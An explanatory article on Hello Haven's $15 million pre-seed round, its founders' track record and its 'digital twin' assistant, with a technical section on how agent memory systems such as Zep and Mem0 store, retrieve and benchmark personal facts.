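# Hello Haven's $15 Million Funding Round and Its Personal AI Digital Twin

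## What did Hello Haven announce, and what can be checked?

Hello Haven is a consumer AI company founded by Frank Addante and Duc Chau. Its assistant, Haven, keeps a lasting record of one person's life and uses it to run errands for that person by phone, text message, email and other apps. The company announced Haven and its funding on September 17, 2026, in a press release titled *Hello Haven Launches with a Personal AI Digital Twin and $15 Million Funding*. Mayfield, a venture capital firm, led the $15 million pre-seed round. A pre-seed round is a company's first outside investment and usually comes before the company has meaningful revenue.

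Hello Haven did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $15 million bought. It also did not name the other investors. Young companies often withhold such details, but Wabi (2026), which makes a rival personal assistant, put its $1.25 billion valuation in the headline when it announced $55 million of new funding six weeks later.

Most of what is public about Haven comes from Hello Haven itself. Readers can check some of it against two older documents, an interview Addante gave before Haven existed and the app's page in Apple's App Store from May 2026, almost four months before the announcement.

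### What Haven does, by the company's account

A product like this is built around a language model, an AI system that has learned to predict text and can therefore answer questions, write messages and choose between possible actions. On its own, the model only produces text. A personal agent is software that uses the model to carry out tasks for one person. The model writes a step, such as searching the inbox for an order confirmation. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model writes the next one, until the job is finished or it can't continue. To use other applications, the agent needs authorised links called connectors. A user who connects a mail account signs in once and grants the agent permission to read messages, send them, or both.

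A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, a limit called the context window. Years of someone's emails, calls and appointments will not fit, so an assistant that draws on that history has to store notes outside the model and add the relevant ones to each request. Hello Haven calls such a store of context, together with the permission to act on it, a "digital twin."

The company says Haven prepares a daily briefing, sorts the inbox and follows up with people who have not replied. It also says Haven places orders, arranges returns, makes phone calls and carries out recurring instructions that the user gives once. Its more ambitious claim is that all of these tasks draw on one memory shared across every channel, so information from a call is available when Haven next handles an email.

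In an invented example, a man texts Haven on Friday evening that his new walking boots are too small and he wants his money back. He doesn't name the shop or give an order number, so the software finds Tuesday's order confirmation in his stored record and gives it to the language model with his text. The model identifies the shop and works out how many days he has left to return the boots. They were on sale, and the shop accepts returns of sale goods only by phone, so the agent calls on Saturday morning. One program turns the clerk's speech into text, the model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The clerk gives a return number and promises to email a shipping label, and the agent adds the number to the man's record. On Monday a label arrives by email from a courier he has never heard of. The agent reads it through the connector to his mailbox, matches the return number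 to the boots, and texts him the label. It then sets a reminder to check in ten days that the refund has arrived.

Each of those steps is ordinary, but with a separate assistant for each channel, the man would have to pass the return number from one to the next himself, which is most of the work he wanted to avoid. With shared memory, one mistake can also cause others. If the agent picks the wrong order on Friday, it will make the wrong phone call on Saturday and wait for the wrong label on Monday.

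### The founder's story

Hello Haven says the product grew out of Addante's own burnout and his attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which makes it hard to sustain attention and keep track of tasks. According to the company, he first built the tool for himself and later turned it into a business.

An interview from before Addante had Haven to sell supports part of this. Kiln's *It’s a new era for mental health in the workplace* is undated, but the co-working company seems to have published it about two years into the Covid-19 pandemic. In it, Addante spoke of his ADHD diagnosis and of working with an ADHD coach. He also described a bout of depression, but gave a different cause from the one in the Haven story. He had half retired to spend more time with his family, his motivation dwindled, and his wife encouraged him to take up work again. He explained the depression by saying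 that, with ADHD, an idle mind lowered his dopamine.

Addante also mentioned the diagnosis in an interview years earlier, in another setting, though this shows only that he said it then. He did not mention burnout in that interview and described his trouble as too little work. The two accounts do not conflict, since a person can burn out at one time and languish at another. He had a commercial interest then too, as he was running TinkerBarn, an accelerator and venture fund with mental health among its three areas of focus. The company is the only source for the burnout and the home-made tool.

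Even if every detail is right, the story is better evidence of motive than of a working product. An engineer who builds a tool for himself can avoid the weak spots he knows about and fix faults quickly, but a stranger who gives the tool access to an inbox can't do either.

### Two million interactions

Hello Haven said in September that users had logged over 2 million interactions since a private beta (a trial for a limited group) opened in August. It also said Haven drew on more than 500 models and technologies and worked with more than 100 applications.

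Of these figures, only the interaction count measures use, and it counts events rather than people. With some assumptions, it can be used to estimate the average number of daily active users. The company said the app opened in August, which was between 17 and 47 days before the announcement. The table divides 2 million interactions by each number of days, then by either 20 interactions per active user per day (someone who sends a few requests and gets a few answers) or 100 (someone who uses the app for much of the day).

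| Beta opened on | Days to September 17 | Interactions per day | Active users at 20 a day | Active users at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1 | 47 | about 43,000 | about 2,100 | about 430 |
| August 31 | 17 | about 118,000 | about 5,900 | about 1,200 |

These are daily averages, and use normally grows during a beta. If it grew in a straight line from zero, the rate on the last day would be twice the average, and the top of the range would be nearly 12,000 active users instead of 5,900.

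The meaning of "interaction" is a larger uncertainty, and it could lower the estimated number of users. The word might mean a message that a person typed, but it could equally cover each reply, each email that Haven sorted unasked, or each call from one piece of software to another. If a mailbox receives 150 messages a day and the system logs two events for each, one for reading and one for filing, that makes 300 interactions a day without the owner doing anything, which is normal for an agent that works in the background. At that rate, about 140 to 390 people would be enough to produce the 2 million.

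The plausible range is therefore 140 to almost 12,000 people, and the published total doesn't narrow it. Any number in that range would be respectable for a private trial a few weeks old, but the total isn't evidence that Haven has found a large audience. It also doesn't show how many people stayed after the first week, how many jobs Haven finished correctly, or whether anyone paid. Other start-ups have been more direct. Konrad (2026), in *Tolan Raises $30M For The AI Companion It Wants You To Trust*, reported a figure of about 250,000 people from the chief executive of Tolan, another consumer AI app. That figure also comes from the company, but it counts people directly.

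The figure of "more than 500 models and technologies" combines different kinds of things. It could include a large laboratory's language model, a speech recogniser or a mapping service. Some suppliers sell access to hundreds of models through a single connection, so a total in the hundreds may not have required hundreds of separate pieces of engineering. The man with the boots needs perhaps five of them, and Haven's ability to pick the right ones matters more to him than the total.

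"More than 100 applications" is closer to something a user would notice, since it presumably counts connectors, but it doesn't measure how much each connector can do. A link that can only read a calendar counts as much as one that can cancel a flight and claim the refund. Connecting to that many services is also no longer rare, so the number alone doesn't set Hello Haven apart, though its connectors may be better built. TinyHumans AI launched OpenHuman, a free, open-source personal agent for desktop computers, in beta on May 13, 2026, and *OpenHuman (TinyHumans AI)* reports that it draws on at least 118 connected services.

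### The App Store page from May

On May 29, 2026, the App Store listed an app named Hello Haven, sold by Hello Haven, Inc., with the tagline "Your Second Brain". The app was free, in English, in the productivity category, and had an age rating of 18+. Four people had rated it, and all of them gave it five stars. Four ratings are too few for the average to be meaningful, and they could all have come from people close to the company. They also don't show how many people use the app, because most people never rate an app.

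The update notes are more useful than the sales text above them because a company seldom announces repairs to a feature it has not built. In this update Hello Haven reported more reliable delivery of scheduled text messages and better handling of email replies, so both channels were in service by the spring, though with some faults. It had also added integrations with third-party apps and opened "Labs", its section for experimental features, to every user. This gave them access to a browser agent, which is software that operates websites by clicking and typing as a person would.

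Set beside the September feature list, the page gives a rough idea of what existed in May:

| Announced in September | On the App Store page in May |
|---|---|
| Lasting memory of the user | Yes, as a promise to remember what the user has said |
| Inbox triage | In part: drafting emails and handling replies, with no mention of sorting |
| Follow-ups and recurring instructions | In part: reminders, scheduled texts and automation of repeated tasks |
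| Orders and returns | No mention, though a browser agent could in principle attempt them |
| Daily briefings | No mention |
| Phone calls | No mention |

App Store descriptions are advertising and leave things out, so the lack of any mention of a feature is weak evidence that the app didn't have it. Still, the ability to phone a shop for the user would have been an obvious selling point, and the company described image galleries and faster file uploads instead. In May, Haven was probably an assistant for messages, documents and reminders, with some experimental agent features, and the phone calls and errands probably came later or weren't ready to advertise.

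All this evidence concerns Apple devices, and no Android version of Haven was known as of early December 2026. Two unrelated products have similar names, so download figures or complaints about them are not evidence about Hello Haven. Haven Day, an Android phone assistant released in February 2026, comes from a different developer, Next Big App, and AppGoblin's *Haven Day* (2026) listed it at about 11 installs. The "Haven" in Product Hunt's *Anywhere Intelligence Kickstarter* is a home appliance that runs a personal AI locally.

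The app was openly listed in May, with an experimental section for "all users", yet its private beta opened in August. A relaunch seems the likelier explanation. Hello Haven may have offered a fairly ordinary assistant in the spring, rebuilt it around the digital twin, and given the new version to a chosen group in August. That would explain why the older page doesn't mention phone calls or returns. It would also mean that some of the people behind the 2 million interactions had been using the app for months, so the speed at which the total built up would be weaker evidence of how fast Haven attracts newcomers. Alternatively, anyone could have downloaded the app but only invited people could use it, and "all users" meant those people. In that case, the first users arrived by May, not in August.

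Reading "August" as August 2025 would also remove the conflict, though few people would read a September announcement that way. Two million interactions over more than a year would come to only about 5,000 a day, or about 250 active users making 20 each. Hello Haven could settle the matter by publishing the beta's opening date and number of participants.

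## Is $15 million a large pre-seed round, and what were investors backing?

By American standards $15 million is a very large pre-seed round, though it is less unusual among personal AI companies with well-known founders. Much of the data on ordinary rounds comes from Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to track who owns their shares. Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026) reports that American start-ups on its platform raised $3.19 billion in pre-seed funding in the second quarter of the year. Few deals exceeded $2.5 million, a sixth of what Hello Haven raised. The average single investment was $276,000, and deals above $2.5 million typically combined ten or more investments.

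A $15 million pre-seed round is far outside the normal range. AI companies took 49% of pre-seed money in the first half of 2026, about the same share as in 2025. That helps explain why a few rounds have grown so large.

### Shares now or shares later

Investors can buy a stake in a young company in two main ways. In a priced round, they agree with the founders on the company's value and receive shares at once. With a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), they pay now and receive shares when the company first holds a priced round. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator introduced the SAFE in 2013 to speed up early fundraising. According to Carta's *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* (2026), 93% of pre-seed rounds in the second quarter used one.

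Most SAFEs include a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money can convert into shares. In Carta's example, a fund invests $1 million with a cap of $10 million. If the next round values the company at $100 million, the fund's money converts as though the company were worth $10 million, and the fund gets 10%. If the next round values the company at $5 million, the cap has no effect and the fund gets 20%. The new investors then buy shares, which reduces everyone else's percentage.

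Hello Haven could have raised the money with a SAFE or by selling priced shares. Shad (2026) found in *State of Pre-Seed* that 77% of early-stage deals on Carta used SAFEs and 15% used priced shares, and that even among rounds of $3 million to $4 million, most used SAFEs. A $15 million round is much larger, and its lead investor often wants a board seat and voting rights, which usually come with priced shares. If the round did use a SAFE, Hello Haven may have only a valuation cap, with no agreed valuation to disclose. US companies that raise money privately usually file a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form gives the amount and the type of security, but not the valuation.

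### What the missing valuation hides

How much of a company $15 million buys depends on its valuation. It buys 25% of a company worth $60 million after the investment, but 15% of one worth $100 million. The value after the investment includes the new cash, so a company worth $60 million beforehand would be worth $75 million afterwards, and the investors would own 20%.

The table extends both cases, assuming that Hello Haven later holds two more rounds and sells 20% of the company in each, and that the first investors hope to get back ten times their money. Early investors aim for multiples around that size because most of the companies they back return little or nothing. All the figures are illustrations, not estimates of Hello Haven's value.

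| Value after the investment | Investors' stake | Stake after two more rounds | Sale price that returns $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 25% | 16% | about $940 million |
| $100 million | 15% | 9.6% | about $1.56 billion |

The undisclosed valuation determines whether a $1 billion sale would delight the first investors or fall well short of their hopes, and how much of the company the founders still own.

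Carta reported a median valuation cap of $35 million on SAFEs larger than $2.5 million. The 75th percentile was almost $60 million, and caps at the 90th percentile can reach $100 million. At the median cap, $15 million would buy 43% of Hello Haven. Founders rarely give up that much in a first round because later rounds will dilute them again, so Hello Haven's cap or valuation was probably well above the median.

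Comparing the round with seed rounds, which normally come next, leads to a similar conclusion. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly survey by a data company and the American venture capital trade association, put the median seed valuation at $18.4 million before the investment. Walker (2026), in *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B*, gave a higher median of $25 million for AI software companies and found that the typical software start-up sold an 18% stake in its seed round. If Hello Haven also sold 18%, it would be worth about $83 million after the investment. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* places the top 5% of seed valuations at $80 million and above, against a median of $20 million. Hello Haven's investors therefore either took an unusually large stake or accepted a valuation that few companies reach even at the seed stage.

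Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, warned that companies which raised money at high valuations must grow fast or risk a "down round", a later sale of shares at a lower price. They reported that the median AI company was valued at $83 million before the investment in its Series A, the round after seed. If Hello Haven is already worth about that much, it could match the median at its next round and its first investors would still have no gain.

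### How other personal AI companies compare

The names of funding stages have no legal definition, so companies choose their own label, and $15 million looks less remarkable under a different one. Stanford and colleagues reported a median of $3.0 million for seed deals and $19.4 million for Series A in the first half of 2026. Hello Haven's round is five times the seed median and about three quarters of the Series A median. In 2025 the median Series A was $14.0 million, so $15 million would have been an ordinary Series A that year.

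Large seed rounds are also fairly common now. CryptoRank's *Seed Funding Hasn’t Stalled, But It’s Skewing Larger*, a repost of a Crunchbase analysis, counted about 360 US seed deals of $10 million or more in 2025, or 9% of the total. The largest rounds are far bigger than what "seed" usually means. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI laboratory Humans& had raised $480 million in a seed round.

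The closest comparisons are companies that also sell AI built around a person's own life or work:

| Company | Announced | Amount | Stage | Lead or main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viven | October 2025 | $35 million | Seed | Khosla Ventures, Foundation Capital and FPV Ventures |
| Uare.ai | November 2025 | $10.3 million | Seed | Mayfield and Boldstart Ventures |
| Eigen | April 2026 | $15 million | Seed | Benchmark |
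| Hello Haven | September 2026 | $15 million | Pre-seed | Mayfield |
| Voyage Labs | November 2026 | $12 million | Seed | Kleiner Perkins |

Eigen's round is the closest in size to Hello Haven's. Lazarus (2026), in *Eigen raises a seed round from Benchmark*, described Eigen's product as an AI "mutual friend". Voyage Labs makes a personal agent that plans and books trips, a narrower job than Haven's. Hello Haven's round is in the middle of this group by size and stands out only because it is labeled pre-seed.

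Rounds outside the table vary widely in size. Wabi raised $55 million in October 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, giving its new investors less than 5% of the company. In the same month OriginalVoices, another digital-twin company, raised £1 million. *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding* (Ramesh, 2026) describes an assistant that handles family schedules, meals and payments by text message. Ollie overlaps with Haven more than most of these companies do, and it raised half as much as Hello Haven nine days before Hello Haven's announcement.

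Hello Haven may have called the round pre-seed because it had little revenue to show. Roseanne Wincek, a co-founder of the investment firm Renegade Partners, said in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026) that a start-up probably needs $1 million in annual recurring revenue to raise a decent seed round, except for "ultra-pedigree founders" who raise "very large rounds with a deck and nothing else". Hello Haven had more than a deck, but a few months in the App Store would not normally attract $15 million from investors, so they probably relied heavily on the founders' reputations.

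### Why Mayfield backed two digital twins

Mayfield had backed these founders before. Addante and Chau started the advertising company Rubicon Project with two colleagues in 2007, and by April 2009 it had raised $33 million from a group led by Mayfield, Clearstone Venture Partners and IDG Ventures Asia. Mayfield therefore knew far more about Addante than a stranger could learn from his CV, including how he behaved when business was bad. An investor may also judge an old partner too kindly, and outsiders can't tell how much Mayfield's knowledge or any such bias influenced its decision.

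Hello Haven was also Mayfield's second investment in a "digital twin" in ten months. In a press release, *Uare.ai Raises $10.3M to Build the Future of Individual Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mayfield's managing partner, Navin Chaddha, gave two reasons for investing in Uare.ai, the first of the two companies. He expected AI to move from one-size-fits-all models towards "deeply personal intelligence", and he said that Mayfield invests in "people first and foremost". Investors make such claims in most funding announcements, but Mayfield's choice of founders supports the second one. Uare.ai's founder, Robert LoCascio, had earlier founded the customer-chat company LivePerson and taken it public, as Addante had with Rubicon Project.

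Uare.ai's twin answers other people in its owner's voice, so that a creator or consultant can reach a larger audience, while Haven runs errands for its owner, so the two products don't compete directly yet. If they competed for the same customers, Mayfield would have a conflict of interest, since it could learn both companies' plans. The products may become more similar, however. LoCascio described his as a "second brain", which was also Hello Haven's App Store tagline in May.

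Two deals are too few to show that Mayfield expects this kind of product to win. A venture firm invests in many companies and expects most of its profit to come from a few of them. Two modest investments in companies with different customers give Mayfield a cheap stake in personal AI in case it becomes a large business. Mayfield could have made both while seriously doubting that either company would succeed.

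### The founders' earlier companies

Addante has been starting internet companies since the 1990s. His first, Starting Point, was an early web search site. He then co-founded L90, an online advertising company that went public in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. He later founded StrongMail, which sold bulk email software to businesses. Chau worked with him at L90 and Rubicon Project, so Hello Haven is at least their third company together. Chau has also worked at Myspace, a social network; Omaze, which raises money for charity through prize draws; and Yieldmo, an advertising marketplace.

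Rubicon Project is the most important part of this record, and the most mixed. It helped websites sell their advertising space automatically. When someone opened a page, its software auctioned the space to many possible buyers and showed the winner's advertisement before the page finished loading. The business grew quickly. In 2010 it took over Fox Audience Network, an advertising business, from Myspace's owner, News Corp, in return for a minority stake in Rubicon Project. By the summer of 2012 its advertisements reached about 96% of the US online audience, according to the measurement firm comScore.

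Rubicon Project went public in April 2014 at $15 a share. The shares opened above $20 but fell to about $16 before the end of the month. Revenue continued to rise for two years, to $278 million in 2016. By then, websites had begun to use header bidding, requesting bids from several exchanges at once instead of one after another. This made the exchanges compete harder on fees, and Rubicon Project was slow to adopt header bidding. Its president and several other executives left in early 2017, and Addante stepped down as chief executive that March and became chairman. Revenue fell to $155 million in 2017, and the shares ended the year at about $2.

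The company recovered under his successor, Michael Barrett. In April 2020 Rubicon Project merged with Telaria, which sold advertising on streaming television, and in June the combined company took the name Magnite. Magnite had revenue of $714 million and net income of $145 million in 2025.

Founders, early investors and public shareholders would judge this record differently. Addante and Chau helped build a company that still exists and makes money almost two decades later, which few founders manage. An investor who bought shares before 2009 and sold soon after the company went public probably did well, though Mayfield's return depends on when it sold. Someone who bought shares on the first morning of trading and held them until the end of 2017 lost about 90%. Magnite's present size is weak evidence of how good a chief executive Addante was, because most of the recovery happened after he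 left the job.

### Does one success predict another?

Economists have tested the belief behind investments like this one, that founders who have succeeded before are more likely to succeed again. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein followed American founders who had raised venture capital, and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded once did so again about 30% of the time, compared with around 20% for first-time founders and for those whose previous company had failed.

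That is a real advantage, and Addante counts as previously successful under this definition because it doesn't depend on how the shares perform after a flotation. But about seven in ten of the previously successful founders did not succeed again. The study's companies also come from an earlier period, when flotation was a more common goal for start-ups than it is now.

Other investors also know about this advantage and bid up the price of proven founders. If a success is worth the same whoever achieves it, a founder with a 30% chance of success is worth one and a half times as much as one with a 20% chance. Without the new cash, the two illustrative valuations for Hello Haven, $60 million and $100 million, fall to $45 million and $85 million, which are 1.8 and 3.4 times Walker's $25 million median for AI companies at the seed stage. At those prices, the founders' record can't justify the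 whole premium. Mayfield must also have expected a bigger success than usual, or seen something in the product or its early use that the public has not.

Gompers and his colleagues also found that much of the persistence came from choosing the right industry at the right time. Addante did that twice, with L90 in the 1990s and Rubicon Project a decade later, but both companies were in online advertising. It is less clear that the same judgement works for consumer AI.

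### From advertising exchanges to a consumer app

Some of the engineering carries over. An advertising exchange receives a request, sends it to many outside systems, compares their answers and picks one in a fraction of a second, billions of times a day. Haven has a related problem if it really chooses among hundreds of models and technologies for each step of an errand. People who have run an exchange know how to keep such a system working when a supplier is slow, fails or changes its prices. Addante also gained experience with large-scale email at StrongMail, though delivering millions of messages takes different skills from understanding the messages in a single inbox.

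Rubicon Project's customers, however, were publishers and advertising buyers. They had contracts and technical staff, and they could measure the results in money. Most people who saw its advertisements had never heard of the company. Hello Haven has to persuade individuals to hand over their private messages and keep using the app after the novelty wears off. A tactless reply to a user's sister may lead that user to delete the app, while a poorly chosen advertisement loses an exchange only a fraction of a cent. A career in advertising may also make some customers warier of giving the company their data.

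Starting Point served the public, but in the 1990s, when people had few websites to choose from and no reason to give a search site private information. Chau's record is closer to what Hello Haven needs because Myspace and Omaze both depended on attracting large numbers of ordinary people, though neither company had to answer users' email on their behalf.

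## How can an AI remember one person across calls, texts and email?

Hello Haven says Haven builds a private "memory graph" of each user's conversations, preferences, relationships, decisions and permissions. A memory graph is a store of facts about people, events and things, linked by how they relate. The company has not published its design, so the best guide to how such a memory could work is other systems whose makers have described theirs, though Haven may differ from all of them.

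Most of these systems keep their notes outside the language model. The model itself stays unchanged, as Dobson (2026) points out in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*. A system appears to remember a person when its software has saved the right note earlier and finds it in time.

### From a message to a stored fact

Text messages and emails reach the software already written, with a sender and a date. A phone call has to go through speech recognition first, which can turn "Ana" into "Hannah" or credit a remark to the wrong speaker, and these mistakes carry over into every later step.

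A language model then reads the new text and writes out the facts worth keeping. From "My sister Ana is vegetarian", it records that the user has a sister called Ana and that Ana is vegetarian. Short messages often make no sense alone, so the software also gives the model some earlier messages. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service of the same name that includes the previous four messages.

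Next, the software must match each fact to a person. The same woman may be "Ana" in a text, "my sister" in a call and only an address in an email. Zep searches its existing entries for similar names and descriptions, then uses a language model to check whether the new entry duplicates an old one. A phone number or email address often identifies the person, but a first name spoken in a call is ambiguous if the user also has a colleague called Ana.

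The fact also needs a source and more than one date. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes when something happened from when the system recorded it. If a user mentions in October that Ana moved house in June, the software needs both months. It also needs the date of the message to work out which day a phrase like "last Friday" refers to. Zep stores four timestamps for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it as out of date.

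Some of these dates are guesses. Zep instructs its model to treat a present-tense statement as true from the date of the message. It would therefore record Ana as vegetarian from the day her sister first mentioned it, even if Ana gave up meat at twelve. The error does no harm when someone is booking a table, but it would lead to a wrong answer to "How long has Ana been vegetarian?"

### Finding the fact again

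When a request arrives, the software has to find the few stored items relevant to it, a step called retrieval. The oldest method, keyword search, looks for items that contain the same words as the request. It works well for order numbers and surnames, but badly when people describe the same thing in different words.

Embeddings deal with that problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zep's lists have 1,024 numbers each. To compare two of them, the software usually computes their cosine similarity:

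cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where the length ‖a‖ is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. For lists of two numbers instead of 1,024, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

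This lets a search for "dinner" find a note about vegetarians. But the score measures how similar two texts are in subject, and it is a poor guide to whether they agree or when each was written. "Ana eats meat" and "Ana no longer eats meat" tend to score as similar because they are about the same subject.

With a graph, the software can also start from a person or thing named in the request and follow the links outward. Zep combines all three methods, reorders the results and puts the best of them into the context window as a block of text with dates. In their experiments, Rasmussen and colleagues gave the model the 20 most relevant facts and descriptions, however large the store was.

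### Booking dinner for Ana

Suppose a woman texts her assistant on March 3, "My sister Ana is vegetarian." On October 8 she says in a call, "Ana eats fish now." In November she writes, "Book dinner for my sister and me on Friday."

| Method | What it would probably return | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text search | The March text, because it contains "sister" | The October remark, which has no useful word in common with the request |
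| Vector store (embeddings only) | Both remarks, among other messages about dinners and restaurants | Which remark is current, unless the software adds dates |
| Graph with dates | Ana is the user's sister; "eats fish", current since October 8; "vegetarian", from March 3 to October 8 | Whether Ana eats meat |

If the woman had written "Ana" instead of "my sister", the plain search would have found both remarks. The vector store may also work well enough, because a good language model that is given both sentences with their dates can work out the order. But the search may not retrieve the October one. "Ana eats fish now" mentions neither a sister nor a dinner, so it could easily rank too low in a store with hundreds of messages about restaurants. The graph doesn't depend on wording in this way, since a lookup follows the link from the user to her sister and retrieves whatever is attached to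 Ana's entry.

It can still get the dinner wrong. Most people would take the two remarks together to mean that Ana now eats fish but still avoids meat. If the software treats "eats fish" as a contradiction of "vegetarian" and returns only current facts, the agent has no record that she avoids meat and could choose a steakhouse with one salmon dish. A more useful record would be "Ana eats fish but no other meat". Since that is only a likely inference, a careful assistant would check it with a single question before booking.

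### What Zep and Mem0 keep

MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known forerunner of today's systems. It treats the context window like a computer's small working memory, and the model issues commands to save text to a larger external store or retrieve it. Zep and its competitor Mem0 instead do much of the saving through a fixed routine that runs whenever messages arrive, but they differ in how much they keep.

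Zep keeps nearly everything, storing it in three layers. The first holds original messages, the second holds people, things and facts, and the third holds summaries of clusters of related entries. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the software keeps the old fact but sets its end date to the new fact's start date. Zep explains on its website that a question about December 1, 2025 can then return what was true that day, while a question about the present returns only facts with no end date. Each fact also links back to the message it came from.

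Mem0 keeps much less. Its basic version stores short sentences and no graph (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025, *Mem0*). After each exchange, a language model picks out new facts from it, using a running summary of the conversation and the last ten messages as context. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or change nothing.

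In Ana's case, "update" could produce the right sentence about fish and meat, but "delete" would remove the only evidence that she ever avoided meat. The model makes this choice once, in October, weeks before the information is needed for a dinner, and the basic version of Mem0 doesn't keep the old fact in case the choice was wrong. Mem0 also has a graph version that is closer to Zep in this respect, because it marks outdated relationships as invalid without erasing them.

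Zep's store is much larger than Mem0's. Chhikara and colleagues measured both in tokens, the units of text that language models read, which are somewhat shorter than an average English word. For test conversations of about 26,000 tokens, the basic version of Mem0 held 7,000 tokens, the graph version 14,000 and Zep more than 600,000. That measurement comes from Zep's competitor, but a large store is likely because Zep repeats information in facts, descriptions and summaries. Keeping more makes a bad judgement easier to reverse, but it also leaves more copies to fix when a fact was wrong from the start.

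### Designs since then

Much of the newer work concerns time and conflicting facts. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for recording dates but ignoring them during retrieval, so the search can return facts from the wrong period. This matches the 2025 paper, in which the language model receives the dates only after the search has chosen its results. The criticism applies less well to the search described on Zep's current website, which filters by date.

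*Agent Zero Memory* (August 2026) is one of the year's more thorough designs. It builds a timeline of events, a graph linking people and things to those events, and a separate memory for documents, and searches all three at once. The timeline records when someone stated a fact and when another fact replaced it. *CALM* (October 2026) describes a system that puts older and newer versions of a fact side by side in a table and tells the model to use the newest version the record supports.

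Letting the newest statement override older ones is a sensible default, and it works for a change of address. It is less reliable for preferences, because a system can't tell from dates alone whether a change is lasting. A user who says "I'm off coffee this week" has not changed her usual order, and the most recent statement about a subject may be a joke in a group chat.

*Memanto* (2026) introduces the term "Memory Tax" for the computation, delay and complexity that a memory system adds. Several of the steps above need a language model, and the software must run them on every message that might matter, including the great majority that nobody will ever ask about.

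### Reading everything, or training on it

The simplest alternative to extracting and storing facts is to give the model the whole history with every request. This avoids extraction errors because the model works from the original words, but it soon becomes impractical for a busy person. If someone's texts, emails and calls come to 10,000 tokens a day, a million-token context window fills up in 100 days. Long before then, the model has to process a lot of irrelevant text to answer each small question, which takes time and money.

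Another option is to train a model on the person's own data, so that the knowledge is stored in the numbers that make up the model. In *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life From a Week of First-Person Video?*, Harris (2025) tried this on himself. He wore a camera for 54 hours over a week, turned the footage into summaries by the minute, hour and day, and used them to train OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The models learned some basic facts about him but made up names for people in the footage.

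An error like that is hard to fix after training. A fact inside a model has no date or link to its source, and it can't simply be deleted. To correct what the model learned about Ana's diet, an engineer would have to train it again and then test whether it still gave the old answer. Training is better suited to things that are hard to write down as facts, such as how someone jokes with a friend or declines an invitation. The essay *guardian angel*, whose author founded a start-up in this field, argues that prompting an unchanging model is not enough for a truly personal AI.

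First Person Labs also wants to go further than today's memory features. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein contrasts its ambition with ChatGPT, which remembers details about its users, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which takes notes on their preferences. The company could pursue that ambition by training a model for each person, keeping better notes, or both, so the ambition is not yet evidence that training works better.

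Haven is more likely to keep its memories in a separate store than to train them into a model. Hello Haven claims to draw on more than 500 models and technologies, and any language model can read a stored note that says "Ana eats fish". Training would tie the memory to one model, so the company would have to retrain for every user whenever it switched to a better one. It could still train a small model for tone and keep the facts in the separate store.

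### How well do these memories work?

Two tests from 2024, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, set the pattern for testing an AI's memory of conversations. LoCoMo consists of ten long, multi-session conversations between pairs of people, with about 200 questions on each. Some answers depend on a single remark, while others depend on several remarks or on dates. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant, and in its commonly used version each chat history is about 115,000 tokens long. Some of its questions concern facts that changed, and *GRAVITY* (2026) counts 30 that rest on a false premise, which the assistant should decline to answer. In both tests, another language model usually grades the answers.

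The most revealing comparison is with the full-context baseline, in which the model reads the entire history. The scores below come from Rasmussen and colleagues and from Chhikara and colleagues. They include results on Deep Memory Retrieval, an older test that MemGPT's developers used.

| Test | Length of each history | Answering model | Full history | Memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Memory Retrieval | 60 messages | GPT-4 Turbo | 94.4% | MemGPT 93.4%, Zep 94.8% |
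| LoCoMo | 26,000 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 72.9% | Mem0 66.9%, Mem0 with graph 68.4% |
| LongMemEval | 115,000 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 55.4% | Zep 63.8% |
| LongMemEval | 115,000 tokens | GPT-4o | 60.2% | Zep 71.2% |

A memory system gains almost nothing on short histories and loses several points on LoCoMo, but it does clearly better on the longest histories. This makes sense because extraction always loses some information, which is worth accepting only when the full text is too long for the model to use well. These models date from 2024, and newer ones handle long texts better, so a history probably now has to be longer before a memory system helps. But the 115,000 tokens in LongMemEval would cover less than 12 days of the busy life imagined above, and Haven promises to remember for years.

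Retrieving facts from a memory system is faster than rereading the full history at every length tested. On LoCoMo, the typical answer took 9.9 seconds with the full history and 0.7 seconds with Mem0. On LongMemEval, Zep cut the time from 28.9 seconds to 2.6 with GPT-4o. An agent that makes calls needs fast memory more than a chatbot does, because a shop assistant may hang up after half a minute of silence, a delay that wouldn't matter in an email.

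The averages also don't show Zep's weakness in recalling what the assistant has said. With GPT-4o, Zep raised accuracy on questions about dates from 45.1% to 62.4%, but accuracy on questions about the assistant's own statements fell from 94.6% to 80.4%. That drop matters because an agent that phones shops and answers email has to remember its own promises at least as well as its owner's preferences.

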